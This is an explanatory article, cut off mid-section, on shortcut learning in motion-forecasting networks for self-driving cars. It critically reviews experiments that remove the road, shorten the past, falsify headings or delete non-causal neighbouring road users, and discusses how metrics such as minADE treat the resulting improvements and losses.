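# Shortcut learning in motion forecasting: why degraded inputs sometimes give better predictions

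## What does a motion forecaster see, and what would count as a shortcut?

Motion forecasting, also called trajectory prediction, means predicting where the road users around a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these predictions so that its planner, the software that chooses the car's path, can rule out paths that would cross someone else's. The most accurate forecasters are neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic to predict the rest of a recording from its first part.

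More information about a scene makes its future easier to predict on average, but two groups found that removing or corrupting information makes many individual predictions more accurate. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) deleted other road users from recorded scenes. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) removed the road, shortened the record of past motion or falsified a heading. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues inferred from the improved predictions that the models may be unable to learn how the elements of a scene are really related. Whether that follows depends on what information the models receive, how researchers score them, and what it would mean for a model to have learned the wrong thing.

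### The task and its inputs

Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, sets a widely used version of the task. In its *Motion Prediction* challenge, a model gets one second of past movement and a map, and has to predict the positions of up to eight road users over the following eight seconds. Each of these road users is called a target.

The input has three parts. The first is the target's past position, heading, speed and size, sampled ten times a second. The second is the same record for every neighbour, meaning any other road user in the scene, near or far, moving or parked. The third is the map, which holds lane centres, road edges, crosswalks, stop signs and similar features as chains of points half a metre apart, along with the state of the traffic signals. Everything except the target's own past is context. Some systems also use raw camera or laser data, as the survey *Trajectory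 Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes, but the two experiments above used tracks and maps.

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets of recorded driving. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) released the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. It contains more than 570 hours of driving in six US cities, which they searched for merges, turns and other encounters and cut into 9.1-second scenes. Nearly half of the scenes contain more than 32 road users. According to *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), it is still the most challenging large benchmark in the field. The other dataset, nuScenes, is much smaller. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, selected 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore and labelled them twice a second. According to *Context-Aware Scene Prediction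 Network (CASPNet)* (2022), the nuScenes forecasting task is to predict a vehicle's next six seconds from at most two seconds of its past.

The Waymo tracks are cleaner than the ones a car has to work with on the road. Ettinger and colleagues produced them after the drives, using software that processed the whole recording, so each position could be estimated from later data as well as earlier data. A forecaster trained on these tracks is therefore exposed to few of the gaps and errors that a moving car's sensors produce, and researchers who want to test how it handles them have to add them deliberately. A degraded input is one from which someone has deleted information or to which someone has added error.

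Before the data reach the network, software usually shifts and rotates the scene so that the target is at the origin and faces a fixed direction. This simplifies learning, but an error in the target's heading then rotates the entire scene.

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that all work in three stages. An encoder turns each track and each piece of map into a list of numbers. An interaction stage mixes these lists so that the target's numbers reflect its surroundings. Current models mostly do this by attention, a weighted sum in which the network computes the weights from the data. A decoder turns the result into paths. Nobody specifies which neighbours matter. A parked van 60 metres away goes into the sum along with the car braking just ahead, and only training on recorded futures can reduce the van's weight.

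Models receive the scene in different forms. MotionCNN, one of the models Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues benchmarked, takes a stack of 25 small images: three for the road, eleven for the target at successive moments and eleven for everyone else. MultiPath++, a Waymo design that both groups tested, takes the numbers directly.

The decoder usually outputs a set of K paths, each with a confidence, because one past can lead to several futures. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) gives K = 6 as typical. A car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either, and its last second of movement may look the same in both cases. A forecaster limited to one path would often get the lowest average error by predicting a path between the two, even though that path would run over the corner.

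### How researchers score a forecast

The commonest score is minADE, the minimum average displacement error. For each proposed path, one averages the distance from the true path over all time steps, and then keeps the smallest of the K averages:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^{\,k}_t - y_t\rVert$$

Here $y_t$ is the position that the target really reached at step $t$, $\hat{y}^{\,k}_t$ is the position on the k-th proposed path, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. Lower is better. Suppose a car drives towards a junction at 10 metres per second and goes straight on, and a model with K = 2 had proposed one path straight on and one to the left (positions in metres):

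| | after 1 s | after 2 s | after 3 s | average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True path | (10, 0) | (20, 0) | (30, 0) | |
| Path A, straight on | (9, 0) | (18, 0) | (27, 0) | (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 m |
| Path B, turning left | (10, 2) | (17, 4) | (22, 6) | (2 + 5 + 10) / 3 ≈ 5.7 m |

Path A is closer, so minADE is 2 m. The left turn doesn't affect the score, and wouldn't even if the model had given it a confidence of 95%. Extra guesses can lower minADE but never raise it, and Ettinger and colleagues found that it keeps falling as a model makes more of them.

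The final displacement error is the distance between the predicted and true endpoints. Its best-of-K version, minFDE, is 3 m in the example. The miss rate is the share of targets for which none of the K endpoints lands close enough to the true one. On Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, the limit is 2 m, so the example counts as a miss. Waymo uses a rectangle aligned with the target's true direction of travel that scales with its initial speed. The rectangle's sides are half as long for targets slower than 1.4 m/s as for those faster than 11 m/s.

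Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, takes the confidences into account. It needs a model that surrounds each path with a cloud of probability and gives each cloud a weight $\pi_k$:

$$\text{NLL} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, p_k(y)$$

where $p_k(y)$ is the probability density that the k-th cloud puts on the true path. Lower is again better. If the left-turn cloud in the example puts next to nothing on the straight path, then cutting the weight of path A from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the NLL by log 9, about 2.2. minADE does not move at all.

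The same trained network can do better on one of these scores and worse on another, depending on how its predicted paths are chosen. Knoche and colleagues chose six paths from one network in two ways. Choosing them to lie as close as possible to the likely endpoints gave a minFDE of 1.03 m and a miss rate of 12.0% on the Waymo test set. Spreading them to cover as many different endpoints as possible raised minFDE to 1.33 m but lowered the miss rate to 9.0%.

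Comparisons of minADE are also safe only within an experiment. Roelofs and colleagues report 0.376 m for MultiPath++, while Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues report 1.34 m. Roelofs and colleagues scored only forecasts for the car carrying the sensors and averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues scored a mix of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists over the full eight seconds.

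All of these scores have a deeper limitation, which matters a great deal for experiments with degraded input. They compare the forecast with the one future that the sensors recorded, and as Roelofs and colleagues point out, that future is a single sample from many that could have followed. In the example, suppose that deleting a parked car from the input makes path A slightly faster, moving its points to (9.5, 0), (19, 0) and (28.5, 0). minADE improves from 2 m to 1 m. But if the driver had gone a little slower and followed the original path A exactly, the same shift would have raised minADE from 0 to 1 m. Whether the shift counts as better or worse therefore depends on how fast the driver happened to go.

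To judge whether an error is large, researchers often compare it with that of a forecaster that learns nothing. The constant-velocity baseline assumes that the target keeps its present speed and direction:

$$\hat{x}(t) = x_0 + t\,v_0$$

with $x_0$ the present position, $v_0$ the present velocity and $t$ the time ahead. It puts a car that is doing 10 metres per second 80 m further on after eight seconds, through a red light if need be. On Waymo's standard validation set, Ettinger and colleagues measured an average error of 11.0 m for vehicles with this baseline, against 1.34 m for a network with full context. The contest is somewhat unfair, since the baseline gets one guess to the network's six and the dataset favours targets that do not travel straight at constant speed. A network with six guesses and no context at all got 2.63 m, which is probably the better comparison, and suggests that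 context roughly halves the error. The baseline has another use, though. It takes no map and no neighbours, so deleting them cannot affect it, and it gives a fixed mark against which to see how far a network has fallen.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by position.

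An ordinary test could not have caught this, because researchers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, and any correlation that runs through the collection holds in both. A model that relies on a shortcut therefore passes the test but fails under distribution shift, when the inputs differ in kind from those it trained on. An overfitted model has instead learned accidents of its training examples, so it does badly even on new examples from the same source.

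Roelofs and colleagues suggest one possible shortcut in driving. Parked cars tend to stand along the edge of the road, so a forecaster could infer the drivable area from a row of them and make little use of the map. This would go unnoticed on most city streets but cause errors where the parked cars are gone. As evidence, Roelofs and colleagues offer a handful of scenes in which they deleted neighbours with no bearing on the target, and the model then predicted paths that broke the rules of the road layout, even though the map was still in the input. These scenes fit the suggestion but don't prove it, because a city street without its parked cars is also unusual, and a network may behave oddly in an unusual scene for other reasons.

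A forecaster can use neighbours without taking a shortcut. If the car ahead brakes, the target will probably brake too, and a forecaster should pick that up. The parked cars are suspect because the target's driver would have taken the same path without them. Roelofs and colleagues call such neighbours non-causal. Even so, a row of parked cars is decent evidence about the road when the map is out of date, so someone has to decide which correlations belong to the task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging.

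The forecasting literature often states the ideal more loosely. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) says that a robust model has to learn the true underlying relationship between what it observes and what happens next. A prediction that improves when information is removed doesn't by itself show a shortcut, though it seems to fall short of that standard. A shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues define it, shows up as a failure when conditions change, but here the prediction improved when they changed. The improvement points to a shortcut only if the deleted input had been misleading the model through a correlation that did not hold in that scene. That will sometimes be the case, but the slight speeding-up of path A also produced an improvement without any shortcut.

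### Three meanings of "better with degraded input"

"Better predictions" can mean that predictions improve in individual scenes. To test this, researchers run the same trained model on the original and degraded inputs and compare the scores scene by scene. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted all the neighbours that human labellers had identified as non-causal, minADE for MultiPath++ improved in 43.0% of scenes.

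It can also mean that the average over a whole test set improves, which did not happen in that experiment. The average error rose for all six models that Roelofs and colleagues compared, and for MultiPath++ it rose from 0.376 to 0.395 m. Predictions still improved in some scenes, but the deteriorations outweighed them. The error of MultiPath++ changed by an average of 0.141 m in one direction or the other, while the net change was a rise of 0.019 m. Averaged over all scenes, the improvements therefore came to about 0.061 m and the deteriorations to about 0.080 m, so they mostly cancelled out.

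Saying that degraded inputs give better predictions can also mean that a model does better after training on them, which is a claim about a different model. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues retrained MotionCNN on the original scenes plus copies without the road, and its error on intact scenes fell from 1.39 to 1.35 m. The degraded copies were therefore useful training material for MotionCNN, but this is much weaker evidence of what the original network had relied on. Leaving an input out of training altogether can also appear to help. In the baselines of Ettinger and colleagues, a network that never received traffic signals had an error of 2.22 m for pedestrians in the set of interacting pairs, compared with 2.73 m for one that did. This gap may be noise, because only about 15% of the scenes in that set pair a pedestrian with a vehicle, and Ettinger and colleagues give one figure per network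 with no spread across training runs.

Individual predictions and retraining results support the inference that models have learned the wrong relationships, but the original networks' average results do not. In the benchmark by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, every network trained only on intact scenes did worse on average under every degradation that affected its input.

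## What happens when the road, the past or the heading is taken away or corrupted?

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, from Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO, based their benchmark's three degradations on failures they had seen when running forecasters in a real vehicle. Sometimes the vehicle had no road information, and sometimes its sensors detected a road user too late to have recorded any past movement. The measured headings of other road users could also be further off than the group had expected, which led to predictions that made no sense. Earlier robustness tests had often added random noise to the tracks without justifying the amount, whereas the benchmark uses an extreme version of each failure.

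### The models and the failures

The group compared four forecasters. The simplest is the constant-velocity baseline. An LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step, receives the target's own past, size and type but no neighbours and no map. MotionCNN and MultiPath++ receive the full context. *MPA* (Konev, 2022) describes the public version of MultiPath++ that the group cites. MotionCNN and MultiPath++ each propose six paths, while the baseline and the LSTM each propose one.

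Waymo keeps the recorded futures of its official test scenes secret, so the group set aside a third of the validation scenes for testing. This gave them 54,903 vehicles, 6,958 pedestrians and 1,784 cyclists. The benchmark counts each road user once, so vehicles get about 86% of the weight in the average error. Waymo's challenge gives the three types equal weight, and MotionCNN's error for pedestrians was half its error for vehicles. This is one reason why the benchmark's error for MotionCNN, 1.39 m, is higher than the challenge result. *MotionCNN* (Konev, Brodt and Sanakoyeu, 2022) reported that result as 0.74 m.

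To simulate a missing road, the group deleted all road information. For a late detection they kept only the most recent observation. For a faulty heading they turned the target's last observed heading by 90 degrees, so that the whole scene reaches the network sideways. These are the results for models trained only on intact scenes (minADE in metres):

| | Intact | No road | One observation | Heading off by 90° |
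|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected |
| LSTM | 5.16 | unaffected | 9.44 | 23.45 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 18.74 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 | 2.49 | 20.70 |

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues attribute the large lead of MotionCNN and MultiPath++ on intact scenes to their use of the road and the neighbours. Some of that lead surely comes from their six guesses. Ettinger and colleagues tested a network without context that also made six guesses. Its error was 2.63 m, about half that of the LSTM here, though on a somewhat different set of vehicles. For the same reason, it means little that both networks still beat the LSTM when the road is removed.

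Late detection hurts MotionCNN more than MultiPath++, which the group reasonably attributes to how each model gets the target's speed. MotionCNN's images show where the target was at each moment but not its speed, so the network has to infer the speed from successive positions, which it can't do from a single position. MultiPath++ receives the speed as a number. Oddly, the LSTM does worse than the constant-velocity baseline, even though it also receives the velocity and so has everything it needs to copy that baseline.

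The false heading does by far the most damage, up to 1,444.8% for MultiPath++. For example, a car driving straight at 10 metres per second travels 80 m in eight seconds. If a network receives the scene rotated by 90 degrees and still predicts motion straight ahead, it puts the car 80 m to the side, about 113 m from its true position. The false heading removes hardly any information. The road, the neighbours and the target's past positions stay in the same places relative to one another, and a moving target's past shows which way it is really going.

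This weakness is due in large part to the benchmark's preprocessing, which rotates the scene by the target's heading. MotionCNN, as Konev and colleagues describe it, rotates the scene to the target's direction of motion instead, so a false heading alone would not have changed the rotation.

### An unfamiliar blank or lost information?

A network can do worse on a degraded input because the missing part held information it can't get elsewhere, or because that part was never blank in training and the network computes meaningless values from the blank. The results so far can't distinguish between these two causes.

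*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much accuracy a model can lose because blanked-out inputs are unfamiliar to it. A standard image classifier was right on 76.68% of photographs, but on only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels in each were replaced with a constant colour. New classifiers trained from scratch on photographs with the same share of pixels replaced were right 63.53% of the time. The missing pixels therefore accounted for about 13 percentage points of the drop, and the other 63 came from showing the original classifier a kind of picture it had never seen.

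Hooker and colleagues call this method remove and retrain. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers it one of the more defensible ways to test which inputs matter, because it controls for distribution shift, but retraining takes so much computation that the method has been limited to small experiments. How much missing inputs disturb a network also depends on its design. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, soon changed its answers as random parts of a picture were removed. A vision transformer, which processes the picture as separate patches, mostly kept its answers even without large parts of it. MotionCNN is a convolutional network that works on images, so one might expect blanks to disturb it badly.

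Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues ran something close to remove and retrain. For each degradation they trained a new version of each affected network on the original scenes plus a degraded copy of them, and then tested it on both kinds. The fifth column below shows how much of the original rise in error disappeared with retraining:

| Degradation | Network | Degraded input, before retraining | Degraded input, after retraining | Share of the rise removed | Intact input, before → after retraining |
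|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No road | MotionCNN | 2.93 | 1.59 | 87% | 1.39 → 1.35 |
| No road | MultiPath++ | 2.30 | 1.81 | 51% | 1.34 → 1.56 |
| One observation | LSTM | 9.44 | 9.37 | 2% | 5.16 → 5.17 |
| One observation | MotionCNN | 3.96 | 1.75 | 86% | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| One observation | MultiPath++ | 2.49 | 2.40 | 8% | 1.34 → 1.28 |
| Heading off by 90° | LSTM | 23.45 | 6.30 | 94% | 5.16 → 5.39 |
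| Heading off by 90° | MotionCNN | 18.74 | 1.46 | over 99% | 1.39 → 1.45 |
| Heading off by 90° | MultiPath++ | 20.70 | 1.31 | 100% | 1.34 → 1.33 |

Removing the road from the input raised MotionCNN's error by 1.54 m. Retraining the network without the road eliminated 1.34 m of that increase, so most of the increase came from the blank input being unfamiliar. At most about 0.2 m came from losing information that the network couldn't get from the rest of the scene.

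The calculation is less straightforward for MultiPath++, because retraining also made it worse on intact scenes. Removing the road had raised its error by 0.96 m, and retraining cut that increase by 0.49 m, leaving 0.47 m. But the retrained network's error on intact scenes is 1.56 m, up from 1.34 m, so 0.22 m of the remaining increase is not due to the missing road. The other 0.25 m is the difference between the retrained network's error with the road and without it. For the retrained MotionCNN, that difference is 0.24 m. So in both designs, once the network has been trained to cope without the road, having the road reduces its error by only about a quarter of a metre, far less than the first set of results suggests.

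However, the quarter of a metre measures only how much the road adds when all the other inputs are present. Hooker and colleagues point out that a model may stay accurate after an input is removed because other inputs carry the same information. Here, the positions and movements of the neighbours also show roughly where the road runs. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues think that the original networks relied on the road more than they needed to, and that the retrained ones learned to make better use of the rest of the scene. This may be true, but training without a road could also make networks more likely to infer the road's position from parked cars, which is the shortcut that Roelofs and colleagues worry about.

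A similar effect appears in software that builds road maps from a car's sensors with the help of an ordinary navigation map. *NavMapFusion* (2025) reports that its system did worse with more than 70% of the navigation map's lines deleted than with no navigation map at all. The remaining lines were still correct, so lost information can't explain that result. Deleting a random 10% of the lines during training made the system more robust and only slightly reduced its performance when the map was complete.

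With late detections, retraining doesn't always remove the effect of unfamiliar inputs. After retraining, MultiPath++ has an error of 2.40 m from a single observation, while MotionCNN gets 1.75 m without being told the target's speed. MultiPath++ has the speed, so missing information can't explain its higher error. The LSTM still does worse than the constant-velocity baseline, even though it has all the baseline's inputs. The error that remains after retraining therefore comes from both lost information and what the network failed to learn.

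MotionCNN's 1.75 m is surprisingly good. Six paths can cover several possible speeds, and the target's place on the road gives some idea of its likely speed. The neighbours' movements would help too, but Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues don't say whether the neighbours' past was also removed.

One possible reason MultiPath++ gained so little from retraining is that its original training may already have included gaps in the past. Konev blanks each moment of the past with a probability of 15% during training, for the target and its neighbours alike, but never blanks the road. If the benchmark kept this recipe, MultiPath++ had already trained with gaps in the past but not with a missing road, which would fit the finding that retraining helped it more with the road. Even so, the network would almost never have trained on a target with a single observation, because the chance of all ten earlier moments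 disappearing together is 0.15 to the power of ten, or about six in a billion. *HiMAP* (2026) instead reconstructs the past of a road user that the tracking software has lost, using stored maps of which places were occupied at each earlier moment.

Retraining removes nearly all of the damage from the false heading, as one would expect if no information was missing. But the error is always the same 90-degree turn, so a network only has to detect that the target seems to be moving sideways and rotate its prediction by a fixed amount. A real sensor's errors vary in size and direction, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the retrained networks could handle those.

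### How far the retraining figures can be trusted

Two training runs of the same design rarely give exactly the same error, so Hooker and colleagues trained every network five times. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues give one figure for each network, without a spread, so we can't tell how much another training seed, the random starting point of a run, would have changed it. A fall from 2.93 to 1.59 m is probably too large to be due to chance. The changes on intact scenes could be, since four of the eight retrained networks do better there than the original and four do worse, and seven of the eight changes are below 5%.

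The exception is MultiPath++, which got 16% worse after training with missing roads. Hagenus and colleagues note in their survey that training on perturbed data often lowers accuracy on clean data, so the drop may be real, but it may also come from one bad run.

Retraining also doubled the amount of training data, so MotionCNN's small gains on intact scenes could come from the extra training more than from the missing road or past. Comparison with a network trained on two intact copies of the data would have settled this, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

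### The predictions that improved

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues plotted the change in minADE for each target as a density curve, which is a smoothed histogram. For networks trained only on intact scenes, part of the curve lies below zero when the road or the past is missing, so those predictions improved. The researchers report improvements in "several cases" without the road and "a significant number" with late detections, without giving counts. The curves mark the median and quartiles, but most are cut off at 2 m in either direction.

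The retrained MotionCNN did better without the road for half of the targets, which is the closest available figure to a count of how often predictions improve. Its average error was still 0.24 m higher without the road, so the predictions that got worse must have changed by more than those that improved.

The group infers from these cases that the models "may be unable to learn the correct relationships in the data". They argue that many predictions improve when the road is removed, and that even more improve after the network has trained without roads. In the abstract, they make this claim without the "may be".

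The increase after retraining is weak support for this. Suppose retraining teaches a network to predict almost as well without the road as with it. Its two predictions for a scene will then be very close together, and which one lies nearer to the driver's actual path will be largely luck, so about half of the predictions will "improve" when the road is deleted. The number of improved cases should therefore rise as a network gets better at predicting without the road, even if it has learned nothing false about roads.

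The results for the false heading support the same conclusion. After retraining, MultiPath++ has an average error of 1.31 m when the heading is wrong by 90 degrees and 1.33 m when it is right. A wrong heading can't contain more information about the future than a correct one, so the 0.02 m advantage must be an accident of training. Differences this small in individual scenes would need no other explanation.

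The group makes a stronger claim about headings, that for more than half of the targets the retrained MotionCNN and MultiPath++ predict better from the false heading than from the true one. It cites the bottom row of density plots. However, according to the caption and the title above the plots, that row compares the original networks with the retrained ones on intact scenes only. If the caption is right, the row doesn't show whether a false heading helps. The version that Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues published in *IFAC-PapersOnLine* in 2023 has the same mismatch. The mistake is probably in the sentence about headings, since the paragraph on missing roads interprets the row as the caption describes it.

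Better evidence for the group's conclusion comes from a scene in which the predictions did not improve. MultiPath++ lost the target's past but still had the road, and it predicted paths that left the road. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had not learned that vehicles drive on roads, which is obvious to any human. This is a reasonable inference, because if the network had firmly learned that rule, a short past should have made its predictions of the car's speed or next turn less certain but kept them on the road. But this is a single scene with an input the network had never trained on, and the off-road paths disappeared after retraining. The benchmark doesn't report how often predictions left the road before or after retraining.

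That recovery also suggests that "unable" is the wrong word, since the same design stopped making the mistake when it was trained on different data. We can conclude at most that the original networks had not learned the right relationship from intact scenes, where the road was never missing and the past was rarely as short as a single observation.

To find out whether the improvements mean anything, someone would have to check which scenes they occur in. If deleting the road mostly helped where the map was out of date or where a driver ignored the lane markings, the networks might be relying on the road too much. If the improvements were small and scattered over all kinds of scenes, luck would be the better explanation. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) makes a similar breakdown for a related question. It reports that giving a forecaster information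 about its map's uncertainty helps mainly when the target's motion changes abruptly, and can hurt when the target is moving steadily.

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues promised to examine the improved cases in future work, but that study doesn't seem to have appeared. The csauthors.net entry for *Manuel Muñoz Sánchez*, which runs to 2024, lists a paper on how far ahead predictions need to reach, but nothing recognisable as the promised study. *SDS++* (Muñoz Sánchez, Trots and colleagues, 2024) is about estimating where a vehicle can drive.

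## What happens when other road users are deleted from the scene?

A forecaster that does worse without the road may have lost useful information. Roelofs and colleagues at Google and Waymo wanted a test in which the right answer stays the same, so that any change in the prediction counts against the forecaster. They looked for nearby road users that had not affected the target's driver, deleted them from the scene, and still compared the predictions with the target's recorded path.

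Traffic data suit deletion tests because a scene is a list of separate objects, and software can cleanly remove one, such as a parked car. It is much harder to know which neighbouring road users made no difference.

### Which neighbours mattered to the driver

To judge whether a neighbour was relevant, one earlier method ran a planner with and without it and compared the two plans. Roelofs and colleagues point out that this fails when two pedestrians are blocking the car's path. Removing either one still leaves the other in the way, so the method would rate both as irrelevant. Other researchers had trained a network to score how strongly road users interact, but such a network could have the same weaknesses as the forecasters under test. Because of these problems, Roelofs and colleagues asked people to judge which road users were relevant.

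The labellers watched the 20-second drives from which Waymo had cut its validation scenes, in a 3D view with camera images. They marked as causal every car, cyclist or pedestrian "whose presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way", including those the driver would have been wary of because of what they might do. When in doubt, they were to mark the road user as causal. Five people labelled each drive, and one vote was enough for a road user to count as causal, which was all that 24% of the causal road users received.

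These rules deliberately keep too many neighbours in the scene. If the labellers missed one that mattered, deleting it could change what the driver should have done, and the recorded path would no longer be correct. The labels also cover each 20-second drive as a whole, so a neighbour that mattered only near the end counts as causal in every 9.1-second scene taken from that drive.

On average, only 13% of neighbours were causal, and the share was below 30% in 93% of scenes. Causal neighbours were 28.4 m from the target on average, compared with 49.4 m for all neighbours. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal and pedestrians the least. Roelofs and colleagues suspect this is because cyclists share the road with cars, while many pedestrians are on the pavement and many vehicles are parked. In 2022, Waymo released the labels and copies of the validation scenes with neighbours deleted. The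 target is always the car carrying the sensors, because the cameras show the street only from its viewpoint.

The labellers did not have to trace chains of influence. If the first car in a queue of five braked, the target behind the queue could end up braking too, but Roelofs and colleagues expected labellers to mark only the car directly in front of the target.

### Four deletions and a strict definition

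To delete a neighbour, Roelofs and colleagues marked its track as invalid at every moment, after checking that each network's code ignored invalid tracks. They made four altered versions of each scene, without:

- all the non-causal neighbours;
- a random selection of non-causal neighbours, as many as the scene has causal ones;
- all the static neighbours, meaning those that move less than 10 cm, whether or not they are causal;
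- all the causal neighbours, as a check that the forecasters react when they should.

They also give a formal definition. Let $X$ be the scene, $Y$ the path that the target took, and $f$ the true relationship between the two. A deletion $\Delta X$ is non-causal if

$$f(X + \Delta X) = f(X) = Y$$

and a network $\hat{f}$ is robust if its prediction also stays the same, for every non-causal deletion:

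$$\hat{f}(X + \Delta X) = \hat{f}(X)$$

This condition does not measure accuracy. A prediction that improves after a deletion violates it as much as one that gets worse, and the constant-velocity baseline satisfies it perfectly.

The condition also assumes that a neighbour with no influence on the target carries no information about what the target will do. Suppose the car in the next lane brakes for a fallen branch that lies across both lanes and is missing from the input. The target's driver brakes for the branch, not for the other car, but the other car's braking still helps predict that the target will brake. A sensible forecaster would use that information and would then fail the test when someone deleted the other car.

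Such correlations can also mislead. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) describes two cars that move alike until they reach a junction, where one turns left. A forecaster that relied on the similarity would predict that the turning car keeps moving like the other, and a self-driving car acting on that prediction could hit it.

### What the predictions did

Roelofs and colleagues expected the deletions of non-causal neighbours to show how fragile the networks were. They didn't expect so many predictions to improve. These are the results for MultiPath++, whose average error on intact scenes was 0.376 m (all distances in metres of minADE):

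| Neighbours deleted | Predictions that improved | Average error afterwards | Average change, up or down | Average gain where better | Average loss where worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causal | 42.7% | 0.425 | 0.153 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| All non-causal | 43.0% | 0.395 | 0.141 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Non-causal, as many as causal | 49.6% | 0.378 | 0.062 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All static | 51.0% | 0.387 | 0.094 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

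The last two columns come from splitting the average change into gains and losses, as before. For the causal neighbours, the gains average 0.052 m over all scenes, or 0.12 m over the 42.7% of predictions that improved.

Deleting causal neighbours, the ones that mattered to the driver, improved practically the same share of predictions as deleting non-causal ones. But when causal neighbours were deleted, the predictions that got worse did so by about 1.5 times as much as the others improved, whereas for non-causal neighbours the gains and losses were equally large.

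The 42.7% is surprising because predictions are still scored against the recorded path. If the driver slowed down for a car in front and that car is deleted, the recorded path is the wrong answer for the altered scene. A forecaster that responded correctly to the deletion would predict a faster path and score worse. Some of the improvements may still have a harmless explanation. If the network had predicted that the driver would give way to a cyclist, but the driver went first, deleting the cyclist would bring the prediction closer to what happened.

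Roelofs and colleagues call the improvements counter-intuitive, although shares near half are also roughly what one would expect if deletions just nudged the predictions at random. In any case, the group introduced a measure in which gains and losses cannot cancel:

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\text{minADE}^{\text{altered}}_i - \text{minADE}^{\text{intact}}_i\,\right|$$

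where $i$ runs over the $n$ scenes. For most scenes the change is at most 0.1 m. A small number change by more than a metre, and a few by up to 8 m, which means that the network is predicting something quite different.

The group tested two more designs, Wayformer and SceneTransformer, which both rely on attention. "All" in the table marks networks that learned to predict every road user, while the others learned to predict only the car with the sensors. A marginal network predicts each road user separately, and a joint one predicts combined futures for the whole scene. The table gives the results for deleting all non-causal neighbours:

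| Network | Intact error | Altered error | Rise in the average | Abs(Δ) | Abs(Δ) as a share of intact error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 5% | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer, marginal | 0.250 | 0.265 | 6% | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 3% | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, All | 0.900 | 0.945 | 5% | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer, All, joint | 0.493 | 0.504 | 2% | 0.170 | 34.5% |
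| SceneTransformer, All, marginal | 0.305 | 0.328 | 8% | 0.081 | 26.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a relative change of 25 to 38%, comes from the last column. It counts improvements as well as losses in accuracy, although Ahmadi and colleagues call the same ratio a performance drop. The average error rose by only 2 to 8%.

The ratio also makes inaccurate networks look better than they are. The "All" version of MultiPath++ has the lowest ratio in the table, even though its predictions changed the most in metres, because its error was already so large. Ahmadi and colleagues ran the same test on a newer design called MTR and got ratios of 21.5% and 19.5%, so the effect is slightly smaller but still present.

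The networks also do slightly worse overall on other scores. For example, mean average precision, which is higher when a network puts high confidence on the right path, fell for all six networks.

When Roelofs and colleagues deleted static neighbours, the average error (minADE) of all three SceneTransformer networks fell, from 0.250 to 0.249 m, from 0.305 to 0.291 m and from 0.493 to 0.462 m. No other degraded input in the experiment improved average minADE. The two larger falls are averages over more than 40,000 scenes, so luck in individual scenes is an unlikely cause. They could still depend on the particular training runs, since there is no measure of the spread across runs. Even if they are real, they don't show that static neighbours had misled the networks through a false rule, because a network might just handle a shorter list of objects better.

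The networks seem to distinguish causal neighbours from the others. Averaged over the six networks, deleting the causal neighbours changed the error by 0.145 m, while deleting an equal number of others changed it by 0.051 m. However, the causal neighbours are also much closer to the target, so a network that had learned only to give less weight to distant objects would show a similar gap.

Deleting only far-away neighbours had little effect on most networks. The SceneTransformer networks reacted more erratically, which Roelofs and colleagues tentatively attribute to their coordinate system. SceneTransformer uses one frame for the whole scene and so has to handle larger numbers, whereas MultiPath++ and Wayformer measure every position from the target.

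### Measuring the change without the true path

Since minADE depends on the path the driver happened to take, Roelofs and colleagues also compared the predictions from the intact and altered scenes with each other. They drew the six paths from each scene on the same grid of half-metre squares, then divided the number of squares that both sets touched by the number that at least one set touched. The result is 1 if the two sets touch exactly the same squares and 0 if they share none.

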